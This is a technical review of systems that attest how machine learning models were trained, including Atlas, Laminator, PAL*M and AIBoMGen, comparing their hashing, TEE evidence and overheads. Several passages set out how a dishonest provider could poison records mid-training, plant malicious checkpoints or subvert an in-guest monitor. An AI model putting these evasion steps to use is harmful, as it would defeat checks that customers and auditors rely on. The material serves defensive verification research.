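A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show them to different people. Those people can catch this by comparing the logs' roots, which is easier if the log is public. Google gives protection against such "split-view" attacks as one reason to record model signatures in a public log. Another reason, from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, is that a company can watch the log for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

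Spoczynski and colleagues go further and say that Atlas's log of operations makes deliberate omissions detectable. The log can't do this alone, because it has no entry for a step that nobody submitted. Suppose the provider trains the finished model further on a second dataset and doesn't submit that step. The delivered weights will then match no entry in the log, but the customer will find out only if it checks for one, and the check will protect it only if it refuses the model when the entry is missing.

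*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a way to make that refusal routine. An organisation would put every outside model, dataset and software package through a gate before using it. The gate checks signed claims about the data, code, software environment, hyperparameters and computing hardware, and allows, quarantines or blocks the item. If the evidence is insufficient, it quarantines the item and records what was missing.

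Tan and colleagues' position paper includes a plan for an evaluation but no results yet. They concede that the assurance depends on how many producers adopt signed records, and a strict gate would probably quarantine most models on public hubs today. They also accept that their checks won't catch every backdoor, because a model can have a complete and accurate history and still contain one if someone poisoned the data before the first record.

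### The prototype and its two case studies

Intel Labs built its Atlas prototype around Kubeflow, an open-source system that runs machine learning jobs as a series of containers, or packaged programs. Atlas adds another container, called a sidecar, that runs alongside the pipeline and follows the job through Kubeflow's standard interfaces. These interfaces report events such as a new file, a changed parameter or a finished step. The team could therefore add Atlas without major changes to the pipelines.

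The sidecar writes its records as C2PA manifests. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, was first widely used in photography and journalism to record the origin and edits of an image. Existing tools had poor support for machine learning models, so the team wrote its own library in about 2,300 lines of Rust. The library collects file hashes, hashes of TDX evidence, signatures and timestamps.

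A separate service obtains the TDX evidence when the sidecar requests it. Finished manifests go to a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's append-only log. Standard Rekor doesn't support Atlas records, so Atlas adds checks that reject a manifest if its signature or attestation measurements are invalid.

For ease of implementation, the prototype also verifies records inside the sidecar, which is convenient for stopping a pipeline before it uses a bad file. An outside customer would need to repeat the checks on its own machine, because otherwise it would be relying on the sidecar, a program in the provider's system, to approve records that the sidecar itself wrote.

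Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. The first used BERT, a language model, and covered the process from adapting the pre-trained model to deploying it. They wrote adapters for both PyTorch and TensorFlow. The second used the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. Each training example contained a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one, and Atlas tracked versions built on two base models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B.

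In these tests, Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time, mostly from generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. Caching earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to 50 percent compared with Atlas's own unoptimised version.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary and plan more extensive ones. They don't give a table of measurements, the length of the jobs, or the baseline they used. The 8 percent might include the slowdown from TDX itself or come on top of it.

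Atlas's percentage overhead could depend heavily on the length of the job. Vandendriessche and colleagues timed a similar step in their own system. Generating the signed record took about 0.4 seconds whether the training lasted 13 seconds or 231, which is 3 percent of the shorter run and less than 0.2 percent of the longer one. If most of the time Atlas adds is fixed in the same way, its overhead on a job lasting several weeks would be far less than 8 percent. If the sidecar writes a new manifest for every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through), the added time would keep rising with the length of the job.

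Spoczynski and colleagues also report no attack tests, such as altering a dataset or swapping the weights. They argue from the design that Atlas would detect a mismatched signature or a tampered pipeline. The case studies are decent evidence that Atlas can fit around existing training software, but they provide very little evidence about how it would perform against a provider that was trying to cheat.

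Another limitation is that the team leaves GPU attestation and training across several TEEs to future work, although most large training jobs need both. Chantasantitam and colleagues also object to Atlas's hashing of whole files, because the host might change a file after it is hashed but before the training code reads it.

### The code Intel Labs has released since

In June 2025 the same researchers, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, announced a public tool based on Atlas in *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*. The command-line program creates, links and checks C2PA manifests for models and datasets. It makes Atlas's approach much easier to try, but its records can be considerably weaker than those in the Atlas paper.

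One difference is that the client in the paper monitors the pipeline while it runs, whereas Atlas CLI starts after a process such as fine-tuning has finished. Spoczynski and colleagues present monitoring during the run as an improvement on attaching provenance to a file that already exists. With Atlas CLI, the user names the files, and the tool hashes them and signs the manifest. A provider could therefore train a model on one dataset and then link the model to a different one.

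The paper's client also signs with a key generated inside the TEE, whereas Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide*, written for version 0.3.0, makes users responsible for generating and managing their own keys. The guide's standard command saves the private key as an ordinary file. TDX evidence is optional, and the guide lists support only for Ubuntu systems on certain Google Cloud machines.

Without TDX evidence, a manifest is a log that the provider signs for itself. Adding a quote helps if the verifier has approved the whole guest, including how it handles the signing key. If the provider can copy that key out of the guest, it can sign more manifests on any computer.

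The verifier also needs to check the right measurements. Atlas CLI uses Intel's TDX Workload Attestation Library, whose example code retrieves the full TDX report and then the launch measurement. A verifier who checked only the launch measurement would usually confirm only the virtual firmware.

Atlas CLI can send records to the public Rekor log, which keeps the signature, a certificate and a hash of the manifest. The user has to keep the manifest itself. If a provider loses or withholds it, the customer can still show that a manifest with that hash existed, but can't read it.

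Intel Labs has also written its own log, the *Atlas Transparency Log Service* (2025), which stores whole manifests of up to 10 megabytes and supplies both kinds of Merkle proof. The January 2026 version still carries a warning that the code is unstable and not intended for production use. Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI* page has the same warning for version 0.3.0.

### Whether a neutral platform could replace the hardware

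Vandendriessche and colleagues want records like these but doubt that the records need TEEs. They criticise Atlas for depending on special hardware, for not using the standard formats for an AI bill of materials (an inventory of a model's ingredients), and for being hard to add to existing pipelines. The last complaint is debatable because the Atlas team worked through Kubeflow to avoid changing its pipelines. Atlas does use a published standard, though one designed for media files.

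The proposed alternative, AIBoMGen, is a training platform that a neutral third party would run. Developers upload a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in a container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record with its own key. Developers can't log in or run their own code, so they have no direct way to interfere with the recording.

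This approach needs no quotes, certificates or Intel attestation service, but it takes away most of the freedom that developers are used to. The prototype accepts only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression on tables and images, and the platform's operators must vet and add any custom script before it can be used. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that TEEs could later make it safe to run a wider range of user code.

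The choice depends mainly on whether the two sides can find an operator they both trust. A small company fine-tuning a medical classifier could plausibly use a platform backed by a public agency. A large AI developer is unlikely to move its main training runs onto someone else's machines, and if it ran the platform itself, the platform's signature would be no more trustworthy than the developer's own word. Hardware evidence is more useful for the large developer because its administrators can't simply write that evidence themselves, provided the chip's keys stay secret.

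### EQTY Lab's signed workload records

EQTY Lab, a start-up, sells a related system called Verifiable Compute. Anand Pashupathy, an Intel vice president, explains in *Verifiable Compute* that the system uses TDX on fifth-generation Xeon processors and connects the protected virtual machine to NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs. Customers can also have Intel's Trust Authority service check the environment independently. According to a Business Wire press release, the British cloud company SCAN has since deployed Verifiable Compute on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips.

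*Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a scheme in which hardware keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start. A session key then signs any code or data the job loads later. The developer gives an auditor detailed logs with all the software and data, and the auditor checks them against the signatures.

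Few developers would want to hand over that much. Petrie and Aarne suggest that approved software could examine the job automatically and use the session key to sign a certificate if the job passed. The auditor would see the certificate and would not need the training code or data, but would have to trust the approved software.

EQTY Lab has demonstrated its records on MindEye 2, a medical imaging model. Tina Morrison, who works for the company, said in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* that a third-party auditor could verify the model's benchmark results without rerunning the pipeline or seeing the underlying data. A tool called Lineage Explorer displayed the steps, including the chips that ran them and their location in North Carolina. Morrison put the overhead at 10 percent of the computing but gave no measurements. Citing a 2023 description of Lineage Explorer,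 Spoczynski and colleagues had criticised it for offering no cryptographic guarantee that files were authentic. The hardware signatures in Verifiable Compute appear to address this.

Hedera, which runs a public ledger, says the product creates cryptographic proof of every computation in training and inference. That seems too strong, because according to Petrie and Aarne, the signatures cover the code and data that were loaded, and the auditor infers the computation from them. Proving the computation itself would take something like a zero-knowledge proof.

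Petrie and Aarne also point out that a developer can run different software that produces no records. Signed records can help a developer show what it did on particular machines, but can't stop it from training another model elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne think records backed by TEEs are relatively quick to deploy and may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. For use between rival states, Petrie and Aarne would rely on such records while better hardware is developed, and add tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for signs of cheating.

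## The case for attesting each operation on the data and the model

A customer could hold a genuine quote from the provider's machine, the correct hash of the agreed dataset and the correct hash of the delivered weights, and still not know whether the dataset produced the weights. The provider might have hashed the agreed dataset but trained the weights on other data. To rule this out, the evidence has to show that approved code ran on this dataset with this configuration and produced these weights.

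Some researchers therefore want the protected machine to sign a statement of that relation each time it does something to the data or the model. They call this property attestation. For a training run, the statement looks roughly like this:

weights = Train(dataset, configuration, architecture)

The quote's measurements identify the code that implements Train, and the hashes identify its inputs and output. The verifier doesn't need to see the dataset or the weights, which helps when either is confidential.

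Atlas also records hashes of each step's input and output files. In the Atlas prototype, a client runs alongside the pipeline and records which files the pipeline used. In property attestation, the program that performs the operation also does the hashing, so it can hash the data it actually uses. Spoczynski and colleagues describe property attestation as complementary to Atlas and suggest that Atlas could include such attestations.

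### Laminator and small classifiers

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first framework of this kind, which uses SGX and aims to make model cards verifiable. A model card is a short document that describes a model's training data, accuracy and limitations, and readers normally have to take the developer's word for its contents.

Laminator has a separate enclave for each kind of operation. The training enclave reads the dataset, the architecture and the configuration, trains the model, and puts a hash of the results into an SGX quote. Other enclaves calculate a dataset's make-up (such as its ratio of men to women), test a model's accuracy, or run the model on a single input.

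Each enclave contains a Python script called the measurer, and the enclave's measurement covers this script. The verifier keeps a list of approved enclaves and the properties each may attest, so an enclave approved for testing accuracy can't issue a proof of training. Adding a new property is easy because it can be anything a Python script can calculate, but someone still has to read and approve the script.

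Shared hashes link these statements. In a poster from the same project, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (2024), Duddu and colleagues give the example of a client who receives one answer from a model. The client could learn which model gave it, which dataset the provider trained that model on, and how accurate the model was on a named test set.

Laminator's measurements added very little time to training. On the smallest model, which predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, they added 35 milliseconds to an 11-second job, or 0.3 percent. On larger models they added 0.01 percent or less. However, the jobs were slow because they ran without a GPU. A movie-review classifier with just under 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train, and today's language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

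Attesting each answer separately was relatively slow. Producing a quote took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while the smallest classifier needed less than one millisecond to load its input, answer and store the result. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and using it to sign each answer. Their table lists this method's overhead as 0.17 to 1.17 percent, but these figures appear to be ratios mislabelled as percentages. In the worst case, the method added 0.88 milliseconds to a baseline of 0.75 milliseconds, an overhead of 117 percent. Most of the remaining overhead comes from rehashing the model for every answer, which a server could avoid by hashing it once and keeping the result.

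### Data that changes after the guest hashes it

Laminator hashes each file while reading it into the enclave's memory. The training code then works from that protected copy, so it uses the same bytes that were hashed. This requires enough protected memory to hold the whole file.

Language model datasets are often too large to load entirely into memory, and popular training libraries leave them on disk by default. These libraries use memory mapping, in which the operating system presents the file as if it were in memory but fetches each record only when the training code reads it.

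The disk belongs to the host, which creates an opening for a dishonest provider:

1. The guest reads the whole dataset and hashes it. The hash matches the reference value.
2. Training begins, and the training code asks for record 40,000.
3. The host returns a poisoned record instead of the original.
4. When training ends, the guest signs evidence containing the approved hash.

The host could return the original record to anyone who asked later, so a second hash of the file would also match. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Atlas has this problem because it hashes whole files and the training code may sample records afterwards. The criticism is fair because the Atlas threat model includes dishonest providers.

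The PAL\*M framework (January 2026) runs on TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. If the dataset fits in the guest's memory, PAL\*M loads it and hashes it once, as Laminator does. If the dataset stays on disk, PAL\*M hashes each record as the training code receives it.

The second method needs a hash that does not depend on the order of the records. Training code normally samples records in random order, because a fixed order can bias the model. If PAL\*M combined the record hashes the way TDX extends an RTMR, each order would give a different result, and the customer would have no single reference value to compare it with.

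### A hash that ignores the order of the records

Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003) addressed a similar problem in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*. They wanted a secure processor to detect tampering with memory outside the chip while storing only a few values itself. They solved this by hashing multisets, which are collections where order doesn't matter but repeats count.

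PAL\*M uses the multiplicative version. It hashes each record to a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime q:

H = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n) mod q

Suppose the prime is 101 and a dataset has three records, with hashes of 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 101. The training code gets 82 whatever order it reads the records in. If the host replaces the third record with another copy of the second, the product becomes 5 × 7 × 7 = 245, and the remainder is 43.

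The guest needs to store only the running product, however large the dataset is. This version also has no secret key, so anyone with a copy of the dataset can calculate the expected value. Two of Clarke and colleagues' three faster versions, which use ordinary addition and XOR, need a secret key. The third uses vector addition and needs no key, but its hashes are much longer.

With a prime as small as 101, forgery would be easy, because a single fake record with a hash of 82 would match the whole dataset. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding two collections with the same hash is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, which has no known practical solution on an ordinary computer for a prime that large. Their proof assumes record hashes can fall anywhere below the prime. PAL\*M hashes records with SHA-256, whose output is only 256 bits, so the implementation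 has to stretch it to the full range. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't describe how they do this, so a reviewer should check it.

### Why each record needs its index

The product is the same whatever order the records are multiplied in, so a dishonest host could change the order in which the model sees the data without changing the product. For example, if the training code asks for record 1 and then record 2, the host could return record 2 first. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that this can affect the finished model, including how fairly it treats different groups.

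PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record together with the index that the training code requested. In the toy example, 5 is now the hash of "first record, requested as number 1" and 7 is the hash of "second record, requested as number 2". If the host swaps the records, the guest hashes "second record, requested as number 1" and "first record, requested as number 2", which are new inputs with unrelated hashes. If those hashes were 20 and 31, the product would be 20 × 31 × 11 = 6,820, and the remainder would be 53 instead of 82.

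The index stops the host from rearranging records, but it doesn't record the order set by the training code. A training script written to use a harmful order would still get the normal value of 82. The customer has to rule that out by reviewing the script and any random seed in the configuration.

PAL\*M also requires the training code to read every record exactly once. If a job stops early or skips records, the result won't match the reference value. For jobs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which takes longer per record but lets the guest check any record individually.

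In principle, the same multiplication could also count passes over the data. Two passes over the toy dataset would give 82 × 82, which leaves a remainder of 58, and three would leave a remainder of 9. A customer who had paid for three passes could tell if the provider had made only two. PAL\*M would need to change its read-once rule to support this.

The customer also learns of any tampering only after the run, and the final value doesn't identify the altered record. A read-only disk image with its own hash tree would do better on both counts, but the provider would have to prepare it in advance, so it suits a fixed dataset better than one that the guest downloads or processes during the job.

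### From a request to a proof of training

PAL\*M separates the party who requests an operation, called the initiator, from the verifier, who may check the evidence months later. A training job runs as follows:

1. The initiator sends the name of the operation, a challenge, and the inputs or directions for finding them. The host saves these to disk.
2. The guest loads and hashes the configuration, the model architecture and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model works with.
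3. The guest runs its training function, with the GPU doing most of the arithmetic. It hashes the dataset by one of the two methods.
4. When training ends, the guest hashes the new weights.
5. The guest ties the operation's name, the challenge, all the hashes and evidence about the GPU to REPORTDATA. It requests a report, and the quoting enclave signs it.
6. The initiator passes the quote to the verifier, along with the weights if they aren't confidential.

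Chantasantitam and colleagues describe step 5 as joining all these items in REPORTDATA, but that field holds only 64 bytes. The four ordinary hashes take 128 bytes, and a multiset hash with a 2,048-bit prime takes another 256. The guest therefore has to put a single hash of the whole list in the field, and the verifier needs the list as well as the quote.

The resulting proof of training is a claim that the training function produced these weights from the architecture, dataset, configuration and tokenizer with the listed hashes. PAL\*M's definition for fine-tuning is similar, but it starts from a base model and also includes the fine-tuning method.

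Neither definition includes a separate hash of the training code. The code is in the guest's image, so the verifier relies on the measurements in the quote to identify it. If the provider could load its own script after boot, the same proof would give the verifier very little evidence of what Train did.

The proof also covers the entire run as one operation and gives no evidence about the steps within it. *Training Witnesses* describes a system that attests each step separately, using code for a single training step that developers have wrapped. The certificate is too large to keep on the training machine, so the software streams it to the verifier during the run.

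A verifier may have an ordinary SHA-256 hash of a public dataset but no multiset hash. PAL\*M therefore has an operation that reads the dataset and attests that both hashes came from it. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. At that rate the full collection would take over nine hours, but the operation would need to run only once.

A verifier who isn't present can't send a fresh random number as the challenge, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a challenge based on a timestamp. For inference (running a finished model), they suggest that verifiers publish random numbers that expire, which would give a provider less time to run the same prompt repeatedly and attest only the answer it liked best.

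### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues gave the guest 32 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory on a server with one H100. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned three larger models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion. They ran each test five times and compared it with the same job on the same TDX machine without PAL\*M, so the results exclude any overhead from TDX itself.

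The paper's overhead percentages appear to be shares of the total running time with PAL\*M, which makes large overheads look smaller, so the table below gives the increase over the baseline instead. The dataset stayed on disk in every test except the two inference tests, which didn't use a large dataset.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
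| Fine-tuning Llama | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| Calculating statistics for BookCorpus | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 74% |
| Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 60% |
| Llama answering a single prompt | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |
| Llama answering 50 prompts in a session | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 13% |

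The abstract gives an overhead of less than 11 percent for common operations. That is slightly too low even by the paper's own method, which gives 11.2 percent for the MMLU test and 11.4 percent for the session. The paper lists the overhead for the single prompt as 66 percent, but the prompt took almost three times as long as the baseline.

Adding a record to the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, whatever the operation, so the relative overhead is larger for faster operations. Hashing adds comparatively little time to GPT-2 training, which spends 43 milliseconds on each record. Calculating statistics takes less than 4 milliseconds per record, so hashing takes more than half as long as the calculation itself.

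When Chantasantitam and colleagues switched to a multiset hash based on elliptic curves, the measurement overhead for dataset statistics fell by 47 percent. The simple version they tried takes longer on some records than on others, which could leak information, so they recommend it only for public datasets.

Attesting a single prompt is slow because the 15-gigabyte Llama model has to be hashed. Hashing took 27 seconds for one prompt and 28 seconds for 50, so nearly all of that time must go on the weights. *KNOX* (2026), which applies the same kind of attestation to systems that combine several generative models, hashes the weights once per run and then hashes only the input and output of each call. On a busy server, this would add very little time to each answer.

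Loading the dataset into memory added much less time than leaving it on disk. It added about 3 seconds to the GPT-2 run and about 30 seconds to the Llama fine-tuning, which had a dataset of only 85 megabytes. A customer with a fine-tuning dataset of ordinary size can therefore avoid the multiset hash.

Every dataset in these tests would have fit in the guest's memory, so PAL\*M's results for very large ones are an extrapolation. GPT-2 trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A trillion tokens divided this way would make about 977 million records, and hashing them at 2.44 milliseconds each would take one processor core about 28 days. That is probably manageable, because many cores can hash different records and multiply their results together at the end. Longer records should also reduce the total, since most of the time goes to arithmetic with the large prime.

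### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked PAL\*M with Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The attacker in their model controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor, and can read, change or replay anything that passes through them. They modelled four versions of the protocol, with the dataset in memory or on disk and the outputs public or private in each case.

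In all four, Tamarin proved that the attacker never learns the keys that protect the report and the quote. It also proved that, for any quote a verifier accepts, the host installed the guest image named in the quote, the quoting enclave signed the quote only after checking the report, and the output is the result of running the named operation on the listed inputs.

The last of these is weaker than it sounds, because the model represents every operation as an abstract function, runOp, that the guest always computes correctly. The model doesn't include failures such as a bug in PyTorch or a training script that ignores its configuration. Tamarin therefore shows that the host can't substitute a different output along the way, but not that the guest's software calculates the right one.

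PAL\*M assumes that the TDX module, the quoting enclave and the guest software are trustworthy. It treats the GPU and the guest as a single trusted unit and assumes that nobody can break the hashes or signatures. Its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks on the hardware.

The Tamarin model also excludes random sampling, because its guest requests records in numerical order. A separate proof by hand covers other orders. It shows that a host could pass off wrong records as the approved dataset only by finding two different collections of records with the same multiset hash.

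This is good evidence that a dishonest host can't cheat by replaying an old quote or mixing up messages. Flaws that allow these attacks are easy to miss in a protocol with this many steps. The evidence doesn't cover the thousands of files of Python and driver code that run inside the guest.

### Why an attested operation can still do harm

A proof of training, like Atlas's records, is equally valid for poisoned and clean datasets, so someone the verifier trusts has to examine the data. Duddu and colleagues expect outside organisations to certify datasets. That is realistic for standard public datasets, but a developer's private training data may have no outside reviewer.

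An approved operation may also be flawed. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person. Attestation can confirm that the provider ran a particular implementation, but not that the implementation is correct. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the noise generation and the model updates inside a TEE so that an auditor can trust that they ran as specified. The auditor must still check that the specified code adds enough noise.

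Several accurate proofs can together mislead a customer. If the provider includes the test questions in the training data, the proof of training and the attested test score will both be correct, but the score will be a poor measure of how the model handles new questions. Comparing the hashes of the two datasets won't reveal the overlap, because the datasets are different files. A customer who thinks of this problem could ask for another attested operation that searches the training data for the test questions.

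The provider can also choose which proofs to show. It could train 20 models with different random seeds, deliver the one that did best on the customer's test with a correct proof of its training, and not mention the other 19.

A more basic weakness is that PAL\*M assumes the attacker is outside the guest. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (2026), Chantasantitam's master's thesis, describes attacks inside the guest, such as loading a malicious checkpoint or corrupting the weights in memory after the system has started. Some model files can run code when a program opens them. If the provider supplies such a file as an input, its code could change the training function or the measurer. A changed measurer could then hash whatever the provider wanted and request a genuine quote for it. A verifier with a reference value for every input would notice the unfamiliar file,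 but an approved file that exploits an undiscovered flaw would pass this check.

Chantasantitam and colleagues (November 2026) accept that this kind of evidence can't reveal changes made while the guest is running, and they apply this criticism to both Laminator and PAL\*M.

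## Whether a monitor can be trusted beside the provider's own code

Atlas, Laminator and PAL\*M all rely on a program inside the protected area to hash files and report what happened. In the fine-tuning job, that program may share a guest with the provider's training script, and the provider may want the record to make the run look better than it was.

Intel designed TDX to protect a trust domain from software outside it. By default, only the guest's kernel isolates programs inside the domain from each other, as on an ordinary computer.

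The kernel decides which parts of memory each program can use, so it can also read or change any program's memory, including the monitor's code and signing key. *Fine-grained process isolation against hostile OS and libraries using Confidential VMs* (Rakotondratsima, Dumollard and colleagues, 2026) lists untrusted third-party libraries and the kernel's full access to memory as threats that remain inside a confidential virtual machine.

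A provider that controls the kernel controls the monitor. An approved kernel is much better, but it has to withstand whatever the provider's code does to it, and one serious flaw could remove the separation between that code and the monitor. The verifier also has to review the rest of the guest. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) describes the software used to train large language models as large and rapidly evolving, so a verifier who has approved one version may soon have to review another.

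### How a shared guest weakens the evidence

Only the kernel can request a report from the TDX module, because the request uses a privileged instruction, TDCALL, and the processor raises a fault if an ordinary program tries to run it. A program that needs a quote must therefore go through the kernel. If the kernel requests reports for both the monitor and the training script, their quotes will contain the same measurements and differ only in REPORTDATA.

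AMD's equivalent technology, SEV-SNP, divides a guest into four privilege levels, and Eisoldt and colleagues note that an AMD report includes the level of the software that requested it. If only the monitor runs at the highest level, the verifier can tell its reports from those of the training script. A TDX report has no such field, so software in the guest has to control which programs can request a report.

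The runtime registers keep every entry, but they can't show an event that nobody recorded. A verifier could require the monitor to add an entry every thousand training steps, so that a missing entry would reveal an interruption. But the entries would still show only that some software in the guest had made them.

Even an intact monitor can sign a false record. Suppose it gets the number of passes over the dataset from the training script. If the script makes two passes and reports three, the monitor will sign a record with the wrong number, even though its code is unmodified and its key and quote are valid. Isolating the monitor doesn't prevent this. The monitor has to observe the passes directly, or someone has to check the computation later.

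### The Atlas sidecar

Spoczynski and colleagues put Atlas's recording program in a sidecar container. Containers on the same machine normally share a kernel, so the sidecar is only as safe as that kernel.

The Atlas paper relies on the TEE to isolate the computation and detect tampering by malicious insiders at the provider. It also requires strong isolation, meaning that Atlas must keep unauthorised parties out of the training system and stop a compromise from spreading beyond it. Neither measure protects the sidecar from pipeline code already inside the guest, and the paper describes no other protection against it. In the BERT case study, Spoczynski and colleagues mention isolated environments for attention computations and weight updates, but they don't explain what separates them or whether the sidecar has its own.

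This is a serious gap, because Atlas's threat model doesn't trust the service provider.

The sidecar hashes files itself but gets its information about the pipeline's progress from Kubeflow, so its hashes are better evidence than its record of events. If the provider can modify Kubeflow, that record is closer to the provider's own account of the run.

Atlas's records are therefore good evidence if the threat is a dishonest model hub or a host tampering from outside the guest, but much weaker evidence if the provider has kernel access inside it. Intel Labs could probably strengthen the records against such a provider by moving the sidecar to one of the isolated positions described below, without changing the record format.

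### Who measures the monitor

A monitor used to verify a training run must itself be verified by something else. The chain of boot measurements can do this if it extends to the monitor's code.

A quote is good evidence about the monitor if four conditions hold:

- **The monitor's code is in the measured image, or approved software records its hash before it runs.** A monitor that measures itself provides no evidence, because a different program could report the same hash.
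- **The verifier can reproduce the reference value.** Someone the verifier trusts should be able to build the monitor from its source code and get the same hash.
- **The quote covers the monitor's signing key.** REPORTDATA contains a hash of the public half, and other programs can't read the private half or request quotes for keys of their own.
- **The provider's code cannot gain kernel privileges.** The provider has no administrator login, cannot load its own kernel modules, and cannot take over the kernel through a flaw.

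Commercial services don't always meet the condition on reference values. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Microsoft's AMD-based confidential virtual machines contain a closed-source paravisor, a privileged layer that Microsoft installs inside the customer's guest. The processor measures the paravisor, but customers can't rebuild it to check the measurement, so they can only compare the hash with one from Microsoft. Amazon publishes its firmware, so customers can reproduce the firmware measurement, but it doesn't cover the guest's operating system, which Amazon modifies with a closed-source tool before launch.

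The same study shows why the timing of the quote matters. Microsoft's paravisor includes a virtual TPM, and the hardware report contains a hash that covers the virtual TPM's public key. This is the right way to link a key to a report, but the paravisor requests the report when the guest starts and stores it, so a customer can't add a new challenge. A monitor for a training run lasting several weeks should be able to request new quotes throughout the run.

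A verifier can check most of these conditions from the quote and the source code. The condition on kernel privileges is harder to check, because a quote can identify the kernel and its settings but can't show that the kernel has no undiscovered flaws. The main remedies are to keep the provider's code out of the guest, put the monitor where the kernel can't access it, or check the training without relying on the guest.

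### Running only approved code

Vandendriessche and colleagues avoid the problem in AIBoMGen, their neutral training platform, by not letting developers run code. They argue that arbitrary user code on the training machines would fundamentally undermine the platform's guarantees, since it could falsify the record.

AIBoMGen runs each job without a TEE, in a container with a read-only file system and no administrator rights, so its protection depends on ordinary software. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a job escaping its container or a flaw in the platform's interface could compromise the process. They suggest strengthening container isolation and adding hashes of the platform's own code to each record.

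Uploaded files are another risk, because saved models can contain code. AIBoMGen uses TensorFlow's safe loading mode, but Vandendriessche and colleagues weren't certain that current versions block all such code. They suggest Safetensors, a file format that prevents a saved model from running code.

Because the platform runs the training itself, it can observe every step. The extra processing time is negligible, so the main drawback is that developers have less freedom.

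A locked TDX guest running a fixed image that the customer has approved could use the same approach with better evidence, because the quote would identify the software. AIBoMGen's users have to trust the operator's claim about what is running. This approach suits the fine-tuning job because the customer has already agreed to the script. It would be much harder for a large AI developer that changes its training code every day.

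### Putting the monitor underneath the provider's operating system

TDX can also protect a monitor from a kernel that the provider controls. Intel added TD partitioning in TDX 1.5, which lets one trust domain contain several virtual machines. According to the May edition of the *TD Partitioning Architecture Specification* (Intel, 2026), the main machine, called L1, acts as a hypervisor for up to three nested machines, called L2. A nested machine can run an unmodified operating system. Intel designed the feature to support Microsoft's Virtual Secure Mode and similar systems.

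For a training job, the monitor would run in L1, and the provider's kernel, PyTorch and training script would run in L2. The two machines use the same memory addresses but have separate permissions for each page. L1 can read, write and execute every private page, while L2 can use only the pages L1 has mapped for it, with the permissions L1 chooses.

The monitor could therefore keep its signing key on a page that L2 can't see. It could also hash a batch of training data and give L2 read-only access to the batch, so that even the provider's kernel couldn't change it afterward.

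Intel states that partitioning doesn't change TDX's measurement and attestation design, and that L1 is responsible for measuring and attesting the nested machines. The usual registers would identify the monitor in L1, and the monitor would hash the provider's software before starting it. The provider could change its training script without changing the monitor's reference value, and the monitor would record the new script. The specification's chapter on TDX functions for nested machines covers only calls to the host, which suggests that L2 must get its reports through L1.

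The monitor must still work correctly, because the TDX module enforces the permissions that L1 chooses, and Intel expects L1 to protect itself from an untrusted L2. The monitor also has to handle interrupts and other events for the nested machine, so it needs some hypervisor code, which adds to what the verifier must review. Researchers have also found flaws in the TDX module's own partitioning code.

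L1 can read all of L2's memory, but only as pages of bytes, so its code has to identify which ones contain the weights, the current batch or the number of completed steps. A change to PyTorch could move any of these. A program inside L2 could help L1 find them, but the provider's kernel could interfere with that program. A practical monitor would probably focus on a few well-defined points, such as the data going into the job and the checkpoints coming out.

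The host has to support partitioning too. This should be easy for a provider that owns its servers, but if a provider rents from a cloud company, that company's paravisor may already occupy L1. Intel's specification gives no performance figures, so the effect on a training job's performance would need testing.

### Confining the provider's programs

*Cabin*, a system for AMD processors, leaves the guest's kernel in place and confines the programs running on it. It runs an untrusted program at a lower privilege level and checks the program's system calls (its requests to the kernel). *Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) reports that system calls handled this way took several times as long as usual. Whole programs slowed much less, by about 5 percent for Nbench, a set of processor tests, and 10 percent for WolfSSL, an encryption library.

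Cabin depends on a trusted guest kernel, so it suits a case where the provider supplies the training script but not the operating system. The monitor could show which files the script opened and which network connections it made, but it would reveal much less about the calculations in between.

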